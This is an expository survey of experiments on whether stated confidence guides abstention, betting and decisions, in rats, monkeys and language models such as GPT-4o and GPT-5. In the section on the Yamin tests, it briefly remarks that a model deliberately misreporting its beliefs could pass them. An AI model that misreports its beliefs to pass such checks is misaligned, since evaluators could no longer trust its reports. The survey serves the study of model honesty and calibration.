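Waiting time gives a continuous measure of confidence. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to categorise odours and varied the difficulty by changing how close each odour was to the category boundary. In the waiting version of the task, a rat went left or right to indicate the main component of a mixture, then either waited for a reward that arrived after an unpredictable delay or left to start another trial. The rats waited longer when a model of the decision predicted higher confidence.

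A reward ends the wait, so on most correct trials the experimenter doesn't learn how long the animal would have waited. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, a study of monkeys, dealt with this by withholding the reward on about 20% of correct trials until the animal gave up.

### The objection that animals learned what to avoid

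The dolphin may have pressed the third paddle without monitoring its uncertainty. Tones near 2,100 Hz led to more errors and therefore fewer rewards, so it could have learned to press that paddle for those tones just as it had learned to press the right paddle for low ones. *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) used formal models to confirm that rewarding the "uncertain" response directly makes an explanation based on learned associations more plausible. It also showed that comparing chosen with forced tests doesn't solve the problem, since an animal that avoids error-prone stimuli will also do better on the tests it chooses.

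One reply was to change the stimuli. If an animal still declines the right trials immediately after the images or the task change, it can't have been responding to the old images. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, ran several such generalisation tests. Another was to delay feedback. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe experiments in which animals received all their rewards and penalties after a block of trials, which made it hard to associate a penalty with a particular stimulus.

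An animal might also press "decline" in response to its own hesitation, or only because it has no strong urge to press anything else. Hampton addresses the first possibility by offering the choice to decline before the test appears, so that the test can't have caused any hesitation. Offering the choice before or after the test, but not at the same time, addresses the second.

Waiting-time experiments can compare correct and incorrect choices on the same stimulus. Suppose a rat perceives each odour slightly inaccurately and is more confident the further the odour seems to be from the boundary. When it gets an easy mixture wrong, it must have perceived the mixture as being on the wrong side of the boundary, usually only just past it. It should therefore be less confident, and wait less time, than when it gets the same mixture right. A rat that had merely learned how long to wait for each mixture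 would wait equally long in both cases.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the primate results, and Smith and Beran argue that it explains some of the important ones poorly. The evidence is weaker for other species. Researchers still dispute the results for capuchin monkeys, and pigeons have not reliably passed such tests.

Some philosophers object that an animal that passes the test may only be assessing risk, without knowing that it is uncertain. This objection matters for claims about self-awareness but much less for claims about credence, which on Ramsey's account requires only that the animal's estimate of its chances guide its actions.

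### The same objection applied to models

A language model also has a history of rewards. Its developers may have trained it to decline questions about obscure people, and its confidence tends to be low on those same questions. Delaying feedback during the experiment doesn't help, because the training is already over.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 questions about obscure names and 100 about famous ones. The model has low confidence on 80 of the obscure-name questions and 20 of the famous-name questions. It declines to answer 80% of the obscure-name questions and 10% of the famous-name questions, at both low and high confidence.

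| Names | Declined at low confidence | Declined at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Famous | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

In the bottom row, confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.71, but only because most low-confidence questions are about obscure names. Within each group of names, obscure or famous, confidence makes no difference and the AUROC is 0.5. The 0.71 is therefore not good evidence that confidence guides abstention.

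Comparing accuracy on chosen answers with accuracy on forced answers would be equally misleading. If the model knows 30% of the obscure answers and 90% of the famous ones, it gets 60% right when it has to answer everything. If its choices within each group are unrelated to whether it is right, it still gets about 79% right on the 110 questions it chooses to answer, just because it avoids obscure names.

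A model that uses its confidence could decline 80% of low-confidence questions and 10% of high-confidence ones, whether the names are obscure or famous. The experimenter can tell the two models apart only because some obscure names get high confidence and some famous ones get low confidence. Otherwise, the models would behave identically.

Dividing names into two groups is crude because obscure names differ in how obscure they are. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used finer controls in a game based on animal research. A model could answer each question itself or delegate it to a teammate, and the aim was to maximize the number they got right together. Ackerman controlled for topic, human ratings of difficulty where the question set had them, question length and the share of characters that weren't letters. For some models he also asked what percentage of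 college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between answering a question correctly in an earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3 across 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. The strongest correlation was nearly 0.5 when confidence was measured by the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead.

Controlling for a model's estimate of how many people know an answer can also remove some of the real effect, because the model may base that estimate partly on its own confidence. An effect that remains after the control is therefore strong evidence, but the absence of one is harder to interpret. A model's low confidence can legitimately come from noticing that a name is obscure, since that is a good reason for doubt. The test is whether abstention follows confidence when obscurity stays the same.

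Asking the same question repeatedly holds even more constant, as with the rats and a single odour. If the model's answers and confidence vary between runs, abstention should vary with them, and neither topic nor wording can explain the difference. An experimenter can also change the question format. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* presented general-knowledge questions with no options, two options or four, which changes the chance of guessing correctly. But the model can see the number of options and use it as a cue, so this control works best alongside others. Later experiments with GPT-4o applied several controls of this kind. Changing the model's internal signal directly also avoids many of the same confounds.

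### False failures

A test can also miss a real influence. If a model has low confidence on half of 200 questions and declines only 2, both refusals will fall on low-confidence questions about a quarter of the time by chance, so even a perfect match between confidence and abstention would show very little. The test is just as uninformative if the model always declines.

Training can produce this result by making a model reluctant to take the action. Some of the models in Ackerman's game hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had answered every earlier question correctly, so their failure to delegate when unsure is poor evidence that they lacked a usable confidence signal. Ackerman suggests this reluctance could explain GPT-5's weak result. He also found that models did worse when they reasoned first, perhaps because reasoning left them nearly certain of whatever answer they reached,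 so there was little variation in confidence to measure.

A model may also ignore or misunderstand the instructions. The experimenter can check by including questions nobody could answer, such as what number is written on a hidden card. If the model guesses even when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty, the experimenter should fix the instructions or choose another action before drawing conclusions about confidence. If it declines those questions but answers ordinary ones regardless of its confidence, that is much stronger evidence that it doesn't act on its own uncertainty.

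### Checklist

1. Specify the confidence signal and check that it varies across the questions.
2. Choose an action other than reporting confidence, and check that the model takes it when the reason is obvious.
3. Set the payoff so that the decision threshold falls within the model's range of confidence.
4. Measure confidence before mentioning the choice, and make sure that both concern the same answer.
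5. Measure confidence again at different stakes, where it should stay the same.
6. Compare questions that match in topic, difficulty and wording, and repeated runs of the same question.
7. Repeat the test on unfamiliar topics and in new formats.
8. Report how often the model took each action, so that readers can tell a real failure from a lack of data.

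## Comparing stated probabilities with choices

Some tests need only a model's written output, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose activations they can't see. The experimenter collects the model's stated probabilities and its decisions about the same cases, then checks whether a single agent acting on those probabilities could have made those decisions.

### Bets against a market price

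In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, an early test of this kind, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had models bet on their forecasts. They first measured how confident seven models were that the events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus would happen. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. They then showed each model a market probability and asked which side it would bet on and how much of $100 it would bet. If a model has given an event a 60% chance and the market probability is 45%, the model should bet on "yes", whatever the size of the bet.

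No model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models mostly chose the wrong side. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, which favours cautious bets, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been. The stronger models could do the arithmetic. Six of the seven always chose the right side in bets on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models also bet exactly the right amount.

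Good calibration didn't predict consistent betting. Across four versions of the experiment, the rank correlation between them ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, and with only seven models, none of the correlations differs reliably from zero.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the models were betting against their own beliefs. The betting prompt told them to make a new estimate after seeing the market probability, and they may have acted on that one. Pal and colleagues' sample betting prompt also contains only one worked example, a bet on "yes", whereas their coin prompt has an example for each side. The "yes" example may have encouraged bets on "yes", and the coin test wouldn't have detected this.

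The same models did better on another test, in which Pal and colleagues challenged the models' answers to factual, scientific, mathematical and coding questions and recorded whether they changed them. A model that acts on its confidence should more readily give up answers it is less confident in. The rank correlation between log-probability confidence and keeping the answer averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's confidence therefore seemed to guide whether it defended an answer, even though that confidence didn't predict which side the model would bet on.

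### Sufficiency

Pal and colleagues had to assume that the models were trying to maximise the payoff in the prompt. A risk-averse model could bet less than this goal requires while still acting on its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues dropped this assumption in a paper that first appeared as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* in February 2026. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked for a decision. They also recorded whether the patient had the disease, but never told the model.

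Their first test is for sufficiency, the condition that once the reported probability is known, the model's action reveals nothing further about the true outcome. Let p be the reported probability, A the action, and θ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. For every action a, sufficiency requires

Pr(A = a | p, θ = 1) = Pr(A = a | p, θ = 0).

Statisticians call this conditional independence of A and θ given p. It should hold because an agent with credence p values each action a at p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0), where u(a, θ) is the utility of a when the outcome is θ. If two patients have the same p, the agent assigns each action the same value in both cases and is equally likely to choose it. This is true for any utilities, so the experimenter doesn't need to know them. It also holds if the agent fears losses, gives extra weight to small probabilities or chooses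 partly at random, provided that the randomness is unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose a model reports a 30% risk for 200 patients and orders a test for half of them.

| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordered | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| No test ordered | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| All patients | 60 | 140 | 30% |

The reported risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients have the disease. But the model ordered tests for 75% of the patients with the disease and only 39% of those without it. An agent that believed every patient had a 30% chance of having the disease couldn't have told the two groups apart. The model can't see the outcome, so it must have used information in the descriptions that its reported risk didn't reflect.

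External recalibration can't fix this. It would replace 30% with the same new number for all 200 patients, so the decision would still carry the extra information.

The test relies on Yamin and colleagues' rule that utilities can't depend on the patient's description. Otherwise, a preference for testing exactly the patients the model chose to test could explain its decisions. The rule also means that some honest reports can fail the test. Suppose a model sincerely believes that two groups of patients each have a 30% risk of illness, but prefers to test the older group because older patients benefit more from treatment. If the older group is in fact ill more often, the model's decisions would predict illness even among patients with the same reported risk, and the test would wrongly reject 30% as its credence.

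### Action-guidance

A model can pass the sufficiency test without acting on its reported probability. The Forth Bridge model answers at every level of confidence, and it passes because its decision to answer gives no information about whether the answer is right. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether the reported probability guides action, using a condition called cyclic monotonicity.

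For each belief b, let q(b) be the list of probabilities with which the agent chooses each action, and v(b) the list of those actions' expected utilities. For any sequence of beliefs b₁, …, b_M that returns to its start, so that b_{M+1} = b₁, the condition is

Σ q(b_m) · [v(b_m) − v(b_{m+1})] ≥ 0.

The dot means multiplying each action's probability by the corresponding difference in utility and adding the results. In other words, the agent couldn't do better overall by using, at each belief in the cycle, its choice probabilities for the previous belief. If it could, at least one of its choices would be worse than an available alternative.

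With two possible outcomes, the condition is much simpler. Let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better action a is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. The average of these values, weighted by the model's choice probabilities, must not fall as the reported risk rises:

m(p) = Σ q_a(p) d_a.

If the only actions are to order a test or not, the share of patients tested must therefore move in one direction as the reported risk rises. At reported risks of 20%, 40% and 60%, a model that tests 10%, 40% and 70% of patients passes, while one that tests 10%, 70% and 40% fails whatever its preferences. With three or more actions, the experimenter looks for values of d_a, not all equal, that make m(p) rise, and the model fails only if none exist.

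If the experimenter doesn't assume a utility function, perverse behaviour can pass the test. A model that tested fewer patients as the reported risk rose would satisfy the condition, because its utility function might favour testing healthy people. A model that tested the same share of patients at every risk would also satisfy the weak form of the condition, so the experimenter must check for strict monotonicity, which requires the choices to change with the reported risk.

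Yamin and colleagues prove that the observed choices match those of some agent whose credence is the reported probability if and only if sufficiency and cyclic monotonicity both hold. They caution that passing this test is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the model holds the belief. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could also pass.

### Results on medical decisions

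Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used statistical models built by a paediatric expert. For each task, they sampled 200 patients and questioned each AI model five times. The AI models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

To measure violations of sufficiency, the researchers predicted each patient's outcome from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error. In the example of the 200 patients, the error would fall by about 11%, from 0.21 to 0.1875.

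| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

A negative figure means that adding the decision made predictions for new patients worse. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. A second measure, conditional mutual information, showed a violation in all 16. The prediction method probably gives a better estimate of the size of the violations, because it kept all five answers about a patient together and so couldn't learn that patient's outcome from the other answers.

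Recalibrating the reports didn't remove the violations, as the example would suggest. Mutual information stayed above zero in every combination and rose in 15 of them. One likely reason is that isotonic regression, the recalibration method, often gives different reports the same corrected value, which discards some of their information.

The results on action-guidance were better. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reported probabilities into five groups from lowest to highest and measured the smallest increase in m(p) between neighbouring groups with different choices. This increase was reliably positive in nine combinations and consistent with zero in six. Only Llama on fever showed a clear violation, a small one of −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama also had the largest positive result, 0.266 on colic, but its decisions there still added 11% to the accuracy of predictions. Llama's reported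 probability therefore guided its decisions on colic but didn't contain all the information it used to make them.

The researchers also checked whether the models reported the same probabilities when told they would be scored by squared error. This rule rewards honest probabilities, so the reports shouldn't change. For both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek R1, they changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's reports typically changed by 22 percentage points when it was told about the scoring rule, compared with 10 when the original question was repeated.

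Another test checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients have high blood pressure, and the risk is 40% for those who do and 20% for those who don't, the risk for the whole group should be 30%. The models usually violated this rule much more than a statistical baseline did. These included models that did well on the decision tests, so a model's probabilities can guide its decisions even when they are inconsistent with each other.

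Random variation in the reports makes the sufficiency results harder to interpret. When researchers repeated the same question, the reports varied by about 10 percentage points on average. Suppose a model has a credence of 45% for one patient and 15% for another but reports 30% for both. If it tests only the first patient, its decisions will contain information missing from the reports, even though the reports are noisy measurements of the credence it acted on. A better experiment would separate the model's stable belief from random variation in any one answer.

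### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief as a hidden quantity that each answer measures imperfectly. They tested models on three kinds of question, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result.

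For every case, a model gave 16 outputs in response to separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, one was a choice among five probability ranges and one was a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assume that one degree of belief, z, lies behind all 16. For decision j, the chance of a "yes" is

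logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z),

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). The constant α_j sets how readily the model says yes, and β_j, which must be positive, sets how sharply its choices change with its belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j. For example, if α_j is 1.39 and β_j is 2, this happens at a belief of one-third. A belief of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of a yes, and a belief of 0.6 gives 90%.

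The numerical report sets the scale of z. Smolin and Wilder assume that reports follow a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Under this assumption, reports average z and vary less when φ is larger.

They estimated these constants from one set of cases and tested the predictions on held-out cases. For each held-out case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. One hidden quantity was enough, since adding a second or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference.

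### The same decision in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to act if the probability was at least 33.3%. The second described missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the event was true and lost 1 point if it wasn't.

An agent that weighs gains and losses equally should make the same choice in all three. With belief z, the bet is worth 2z − (1 − z) points on average, so it is worth taking when z is above one-third. The threshold is the same when the stakes are losses, because acting avoids an expected loss of 2z and risks an expected loss of 1 − z. In general, a ratio of r to 1 gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

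They then estimated the belief at which each model switched, comparing Gemma 3 4B, a small model, with the larger Qwen3 32B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the wording had little effect on when it switched. The weaker models switched at different beliefs depending on the wording, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This could be a dislike of risk, which is another reason not to assume a utility function.

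The stronger models were also more predictable in unfamiliar conditions. Smolin and Wilder trained their statistical model on two of the three wordings, or two of the three subjects, and tested it on the third. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models even when both the wording and the subject were new, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker ones. The hidden belief therefore reflects more than a model's habits on one kind of question.

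For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy that all the other answers gave together. It was a much worse summary for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that some weaker models may have degrees of belief but not hold them as probabilities. Such a model could rank patients correctly by risk and choose accordingly, even if its reports and thresholds didn't fit together numerically.

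The best models' decisions also contained little information about the true outcome beyond the inferred belief. The average violation was under 5% on Smolin and Wilder's measure, compared with 25% for the example of the 200 patients given a 30% risk. However, Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing. This made sufficiency easier to satisfy than in Yamin and colleagues' test, where the report had to come from a separate answer.

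The prompts may also have made the models look more consistent. All the prompts asked for reasoning first, and 12 of the 13 decisions gave a threshold, costs or odds, so a model could write out a probability and compare it with the threshold. A model that does this is using its estimate, but the result is weaker evidence about what it does when the prompt doesn't suggest working out a probability.

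### What has changed since the betting experiment

Pal and colleagues' results probably differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because they tested different models. The strongest model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder's models included GPT-5.6 Terra. More capable models were also more consistent within Smolin and Wilder's experiment, where every model answered the same prompts.

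The studies also measured consistency differently. Pal and colleagues counted a bet as inconsistent if the model's earlier stated probability favored the opposite bet at the market probability. If the stated probability was 52% and the market probability was 50%, a small random change in the model's answer could reverse which bet was right. Smolin and Wilder estimated each belief from several answers and, in their main analysis, let each decision have its own threshold. A weak model could therefore do badly on the betting test even if a hidden belief partly predicts its choices. No one has shown that today's strongest models would pass the original betting test, but the older result is no longer good evidence that strong models' choices in general are unrelated to their stated probabilities.

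Smolin and Wilder's results also bear on whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability in five separate continuations of each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than they predicted decisions that followed the same one. Comparing answers and decisions from separate conversations is therefore informative, but a mismatch may mean that the model reached different beliefs in each.

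### Fit without causation

Yamin and colleagues have a model state a probability and make a decision in separate conversations, so the stated number can't cause the decision. A single internal state could produce both, or two separate processes could produce them from the same details, such as the patient's age and blood pressure.

A number from outside the model could also pass Yamin and colleagues' tests. Suppose a hospital's risk calculator assigned patients the same probabilities that the model's decisions followed. Replacing the model's reports with the calculator's scores would still satisfy both conditions, even though the model had no access to those scores. The tests can therefore rule out a number as the credence behind a set of decisions, but they can't identify the process that produced the decisions.

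## Testing whether abstention follows confidence

A model might decline a question because it is unsure of its answer, or because the question resembles ones it learned to decline in training. Kumaran and colleagues tried to tell these apart in the first two phases of a four-phase experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Phase 1 measures the model's confidence, and Phase 2 adds the option to abstain. Phases 3 and 4 test what causes the relationship between confidence and abstention, so they would be of little use if the first two phases had shown no relationship.

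### Phases 1 and 2

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. SimpleQA has no answer options, so Kumaran and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 3 12B, write three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". Models replied with a single digit and no reasoning.

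The main analysis covers GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In Phase 1, it answered 63.7% of 1,000 questions correctly. Its rescaled log-probability confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75.

In Phase 2, the model could abstain by choosing option 5. The prompt included an instruction to do so if it didn't see a clearly correct answer, a warning that some questions might not have one, and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question actually had a correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

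It was therefore right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only 5.4 points better than when it had to answer everything. Its abstention seems to follow its confidence only loosely, because declining the 566 questions on which it was least confident would have given it an accuracy of roughly 80% on the rest. That estimate is based on an AUROC of 0.75 and assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.

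### Reading the curve

Kumaran and colleagues measured the relationship with logistic regression:

Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D)).

C is the Phase 1 confidence from 0 to 1, and D is a score for the question's difficulty. A negative β_C means the model abstains less often when it is more confident. With confidence as the only predictor, β_C was −4.87 for GPT-4o. The indifference point, where the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, was 77% confidence.

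With that slope and midpoint, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^(4.87(C − 0.77))). It gives about a 73% chance of abstaining at 57% confidence and about a 27% chance at 97%. Near the middle of the curve, 10 more points of confidence lower the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. A model with a strict threshold would abstain on every question below 77% confidence and answer every question above it, but GPT-4o still declined about a quarter of the questions on which it was nearly certain.

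Some of this looseness may come from the measurement, because a model may favour a different answer in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. For Gemma 3 27B, the Phase 1 choice was still the most probable of the four real options on 78% of the questions it answered in Phase 2, but on only 67% of those it declined. Such changes would flatten the curve even if the model strictly followed its Phase 2 confidence.

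The 77% figure is less certain than the slope. The published intercept of the confidence-only regression, 2.746, puts the indifference point at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The regression with every control puts it at about 77% for an average question. The two figures should nearly agree, because both regressions use the same 1,000 decisions and the controls have little influence. One of the published intercepts may therefore be a mistake. If the indifference point is 56%, GPT-4o would abstain on about 49% of questions at 57% confidence and 12% at 97%. But the slope, which is the evidence that abstention follows confidence, is similar in both regressions.

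### Controls for difficulty, retrievable knowledge and wording

Kumaran and colleagues added three kinds of control to the regression to check whether features of the question could explain the relationship. They measured difficulty by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question, with the options in different positions, and taking the share of correct answers. They measured retrievable knowledge by searching Wikipedia and scoring how closely the question matched the opening text of up to three articles. To control for wording and topic, they used a separate program to turn each question into 384 numbers, which they condensed to ten.

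With all the predictors in one regression, a change of one standard deviation in confidence had an effect of 0.99 on the logistic scale, about ten times that of any other predictor. Confidence was also the best predictor when each was tested alone. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much a predictor improves on assuming the same abstention rate for every question, was 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for wording and 0.005 for retrievable knowledge. A perfect predictor would score 1, so even confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

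The difficulty control is the most convincing of the three because it measures how often the same model gets the same question right, and most questions about obscure people would score badly on it. The other two are crude: the Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 questions and scored them all zero, and the ten numbers used to represent wording captured only 23% of the variation in the original 384. None of the controls directly measures how familiar a name is to the model, so a habit of declining questions about unfamiliar names could still explain part of the effect.

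### Differences between models

Three other models showed the same relationship. The slopes for these three come from regressions that include difficulty.

| Model | Correct in Phase 1 | Abstained in Phase 2 | Indifference point | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | −5.57 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | −4.51 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | −4.87 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | −5.46 |

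The slopes are similar, but the indifference points are far apart. At 60% confidence, Gemma would usually answer, while DeepSeek would usually decline. The abstention rate alone is therefore little help in judging whether a model uses its confidence, since models that abstain at different rates can be equally sensitive to it. For Gemma, difficulty still predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for confidence. But the difficulty score came from GPT-4o's runs and had a correlation of only 0.44 with Gemma's own accuracy, so it was a weaker control for Gemma.

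Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their result therefore applies to models that abstain fairly often when urged to, and Llama may be much like the Forth Bridge model. They didn't strictly need to exclude it. With about 40 refusals in 1,000 questions, an AUROC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to distinguish it from chance.

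The cautious prompt matters more because it told models to abstain unless they saw a clearly correct answer, which is close to telling them to consult their confidence. Phase 2 therefore shows that models can act on confidence when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted. The indifference points also partly reflect this wording, so they aren't natural thresholds. The prompt also falsely said that some questions had no correct option, so a model might choose 5 because it judged all four options wrong, rather than because it was unsure which was right. That judgement would also tend to go with low confidence in any one option.

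### When the option itself causes abstention

Giving models the option to abstain can make them abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an answer option to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. The paper's current version covers models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These three chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

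The models got about 66% of the declined questions right when asked again without the option to abstain. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could answer these questions and weren't genuinely uncertain when they abstained. But guessing would get 50% right, and the three models averaged 79% on the full sets, so they were less reliable than usual on the questions they declined. A system that is 66% confident in an answer has good reason to decline if mistakes are serious enough.

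In logic, "Unknown" can also mean that the premises don't settle the matter, and "Unknown" in this sense is the correct answer to other items in both question sets. For at least 94.6% of their abstentions, the models gave as the reason that the question was unanswerable. So they may have been answering the logic problem wrongly more often than they were declining to answer it.

The extra option had little effect on multiple-choice questions. On LogiQA, a set of reasoning problems, the three models scored between 51% and 73% but chose "Unknown" only 4% to 7% of the time. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment had similar accuracy in Phase 1 but abstained far more often in Phase 2. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that the cautious prompt, rather than the fifth option itself, produced most of those abstentions.

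### The Delegate Game

Ackerman gave models an action that they are unlikely to have learned as a response to hard questions. In his Delegate Game, a model answers each question or leaves it to a teammate, aiming to maximise their joint score. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers and whether the teammate got each one right. The game used 447 science problems from the GPQA benchmark and 500 questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

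A model that has only learned to say "I don't know" about obscure subjects would have trouble with this game, because the right choice depends on the teammate as well as the question. The model should answer when its confidence is higher than the teammate's accuracy and delegate when it is lower. At 60% confidence, for example, it should answer if the teammate is right 40% of the time but delegate if the teammate is right 80% of the time. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, but they could do that just by counting the teammate's correct answers. The evidence about whether they acted on their own confidence therefore comes from which questions they delegated.

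That evidence was positive but weak. After Ackerman's controls, the correlation with earlier correctness was at most 0.3, and only a few models showed it reliably on all four question sets. The spread of answer probabilities gave clearer results. Most of the models that provided these probabilities passed on both multiple-choice sets. Newer models generally did better, but the most recent ones in the study date from August 2025.

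Models also used misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that reliably predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

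A model could pass the test without using its confidence if the answers and the option to delegate compete for probability, because it would then delegate whenever no answer was more probable than delegating. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose whether to answer and was shown the question again only if it chose to. The models he retested still generally passed, but by smaller margins.

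He also compared delegating with an ordinary choice to pass, in a game where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The models' estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer influenced passing more than delegating. The unfamiliar delegation format therefore seems to have reduced, but not removed, the influence of how hard a question looks.

### The Second Chance Game

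Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. Ackerman shows the model a question from an earlier test without the answer it gave, tells it that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To change its answer on purpose, the model has to work out what it would have said.

Some answers change just because the prompt is different. To allow for this, Ackerman measured how often each model changed its answer when told that the first one had been "lost in transmission". Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after that message and 60% after being told that it was wrong. The increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the model scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

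A model could also get a high score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked whether the new answers were more accurate than chance on questions the model had first got wrong, whether they tended to be its original second choice, and whether its answer probabilities had become more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. The non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed only on GPQA. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also changed their answers more often, but their probabilities became more spread out, so added randomness could explain their scores.

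OpenAI's models did well here but were often reluctant to delegate in the other game, so the two games seem to measure different abilities. Ackerman compares the difference to the tip-of-the-tongue experience, when a person feels sure they know a word but can't say it. If a model can judge whether it will be right without knowing what it will say, it may be judging by something in the question, such as a familiar name.

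### Familiar names or confidence in the answer

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) proposed a mechanism of this kind. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to films, cities, songs and basketball players that the model could recall facts about, and another responded to those it couldn't. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

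Obscure questions about familiar names help distinguish abstention based on confidence in the answer from abstention based on name recognition. Suppose a model knows when the Forth Bridge opened but not how many rivets it contains. If its abstention follows confidence, it should decline the question about rivets, whereas if abstention depends only on recognising the bridge, it should attempt both questions.

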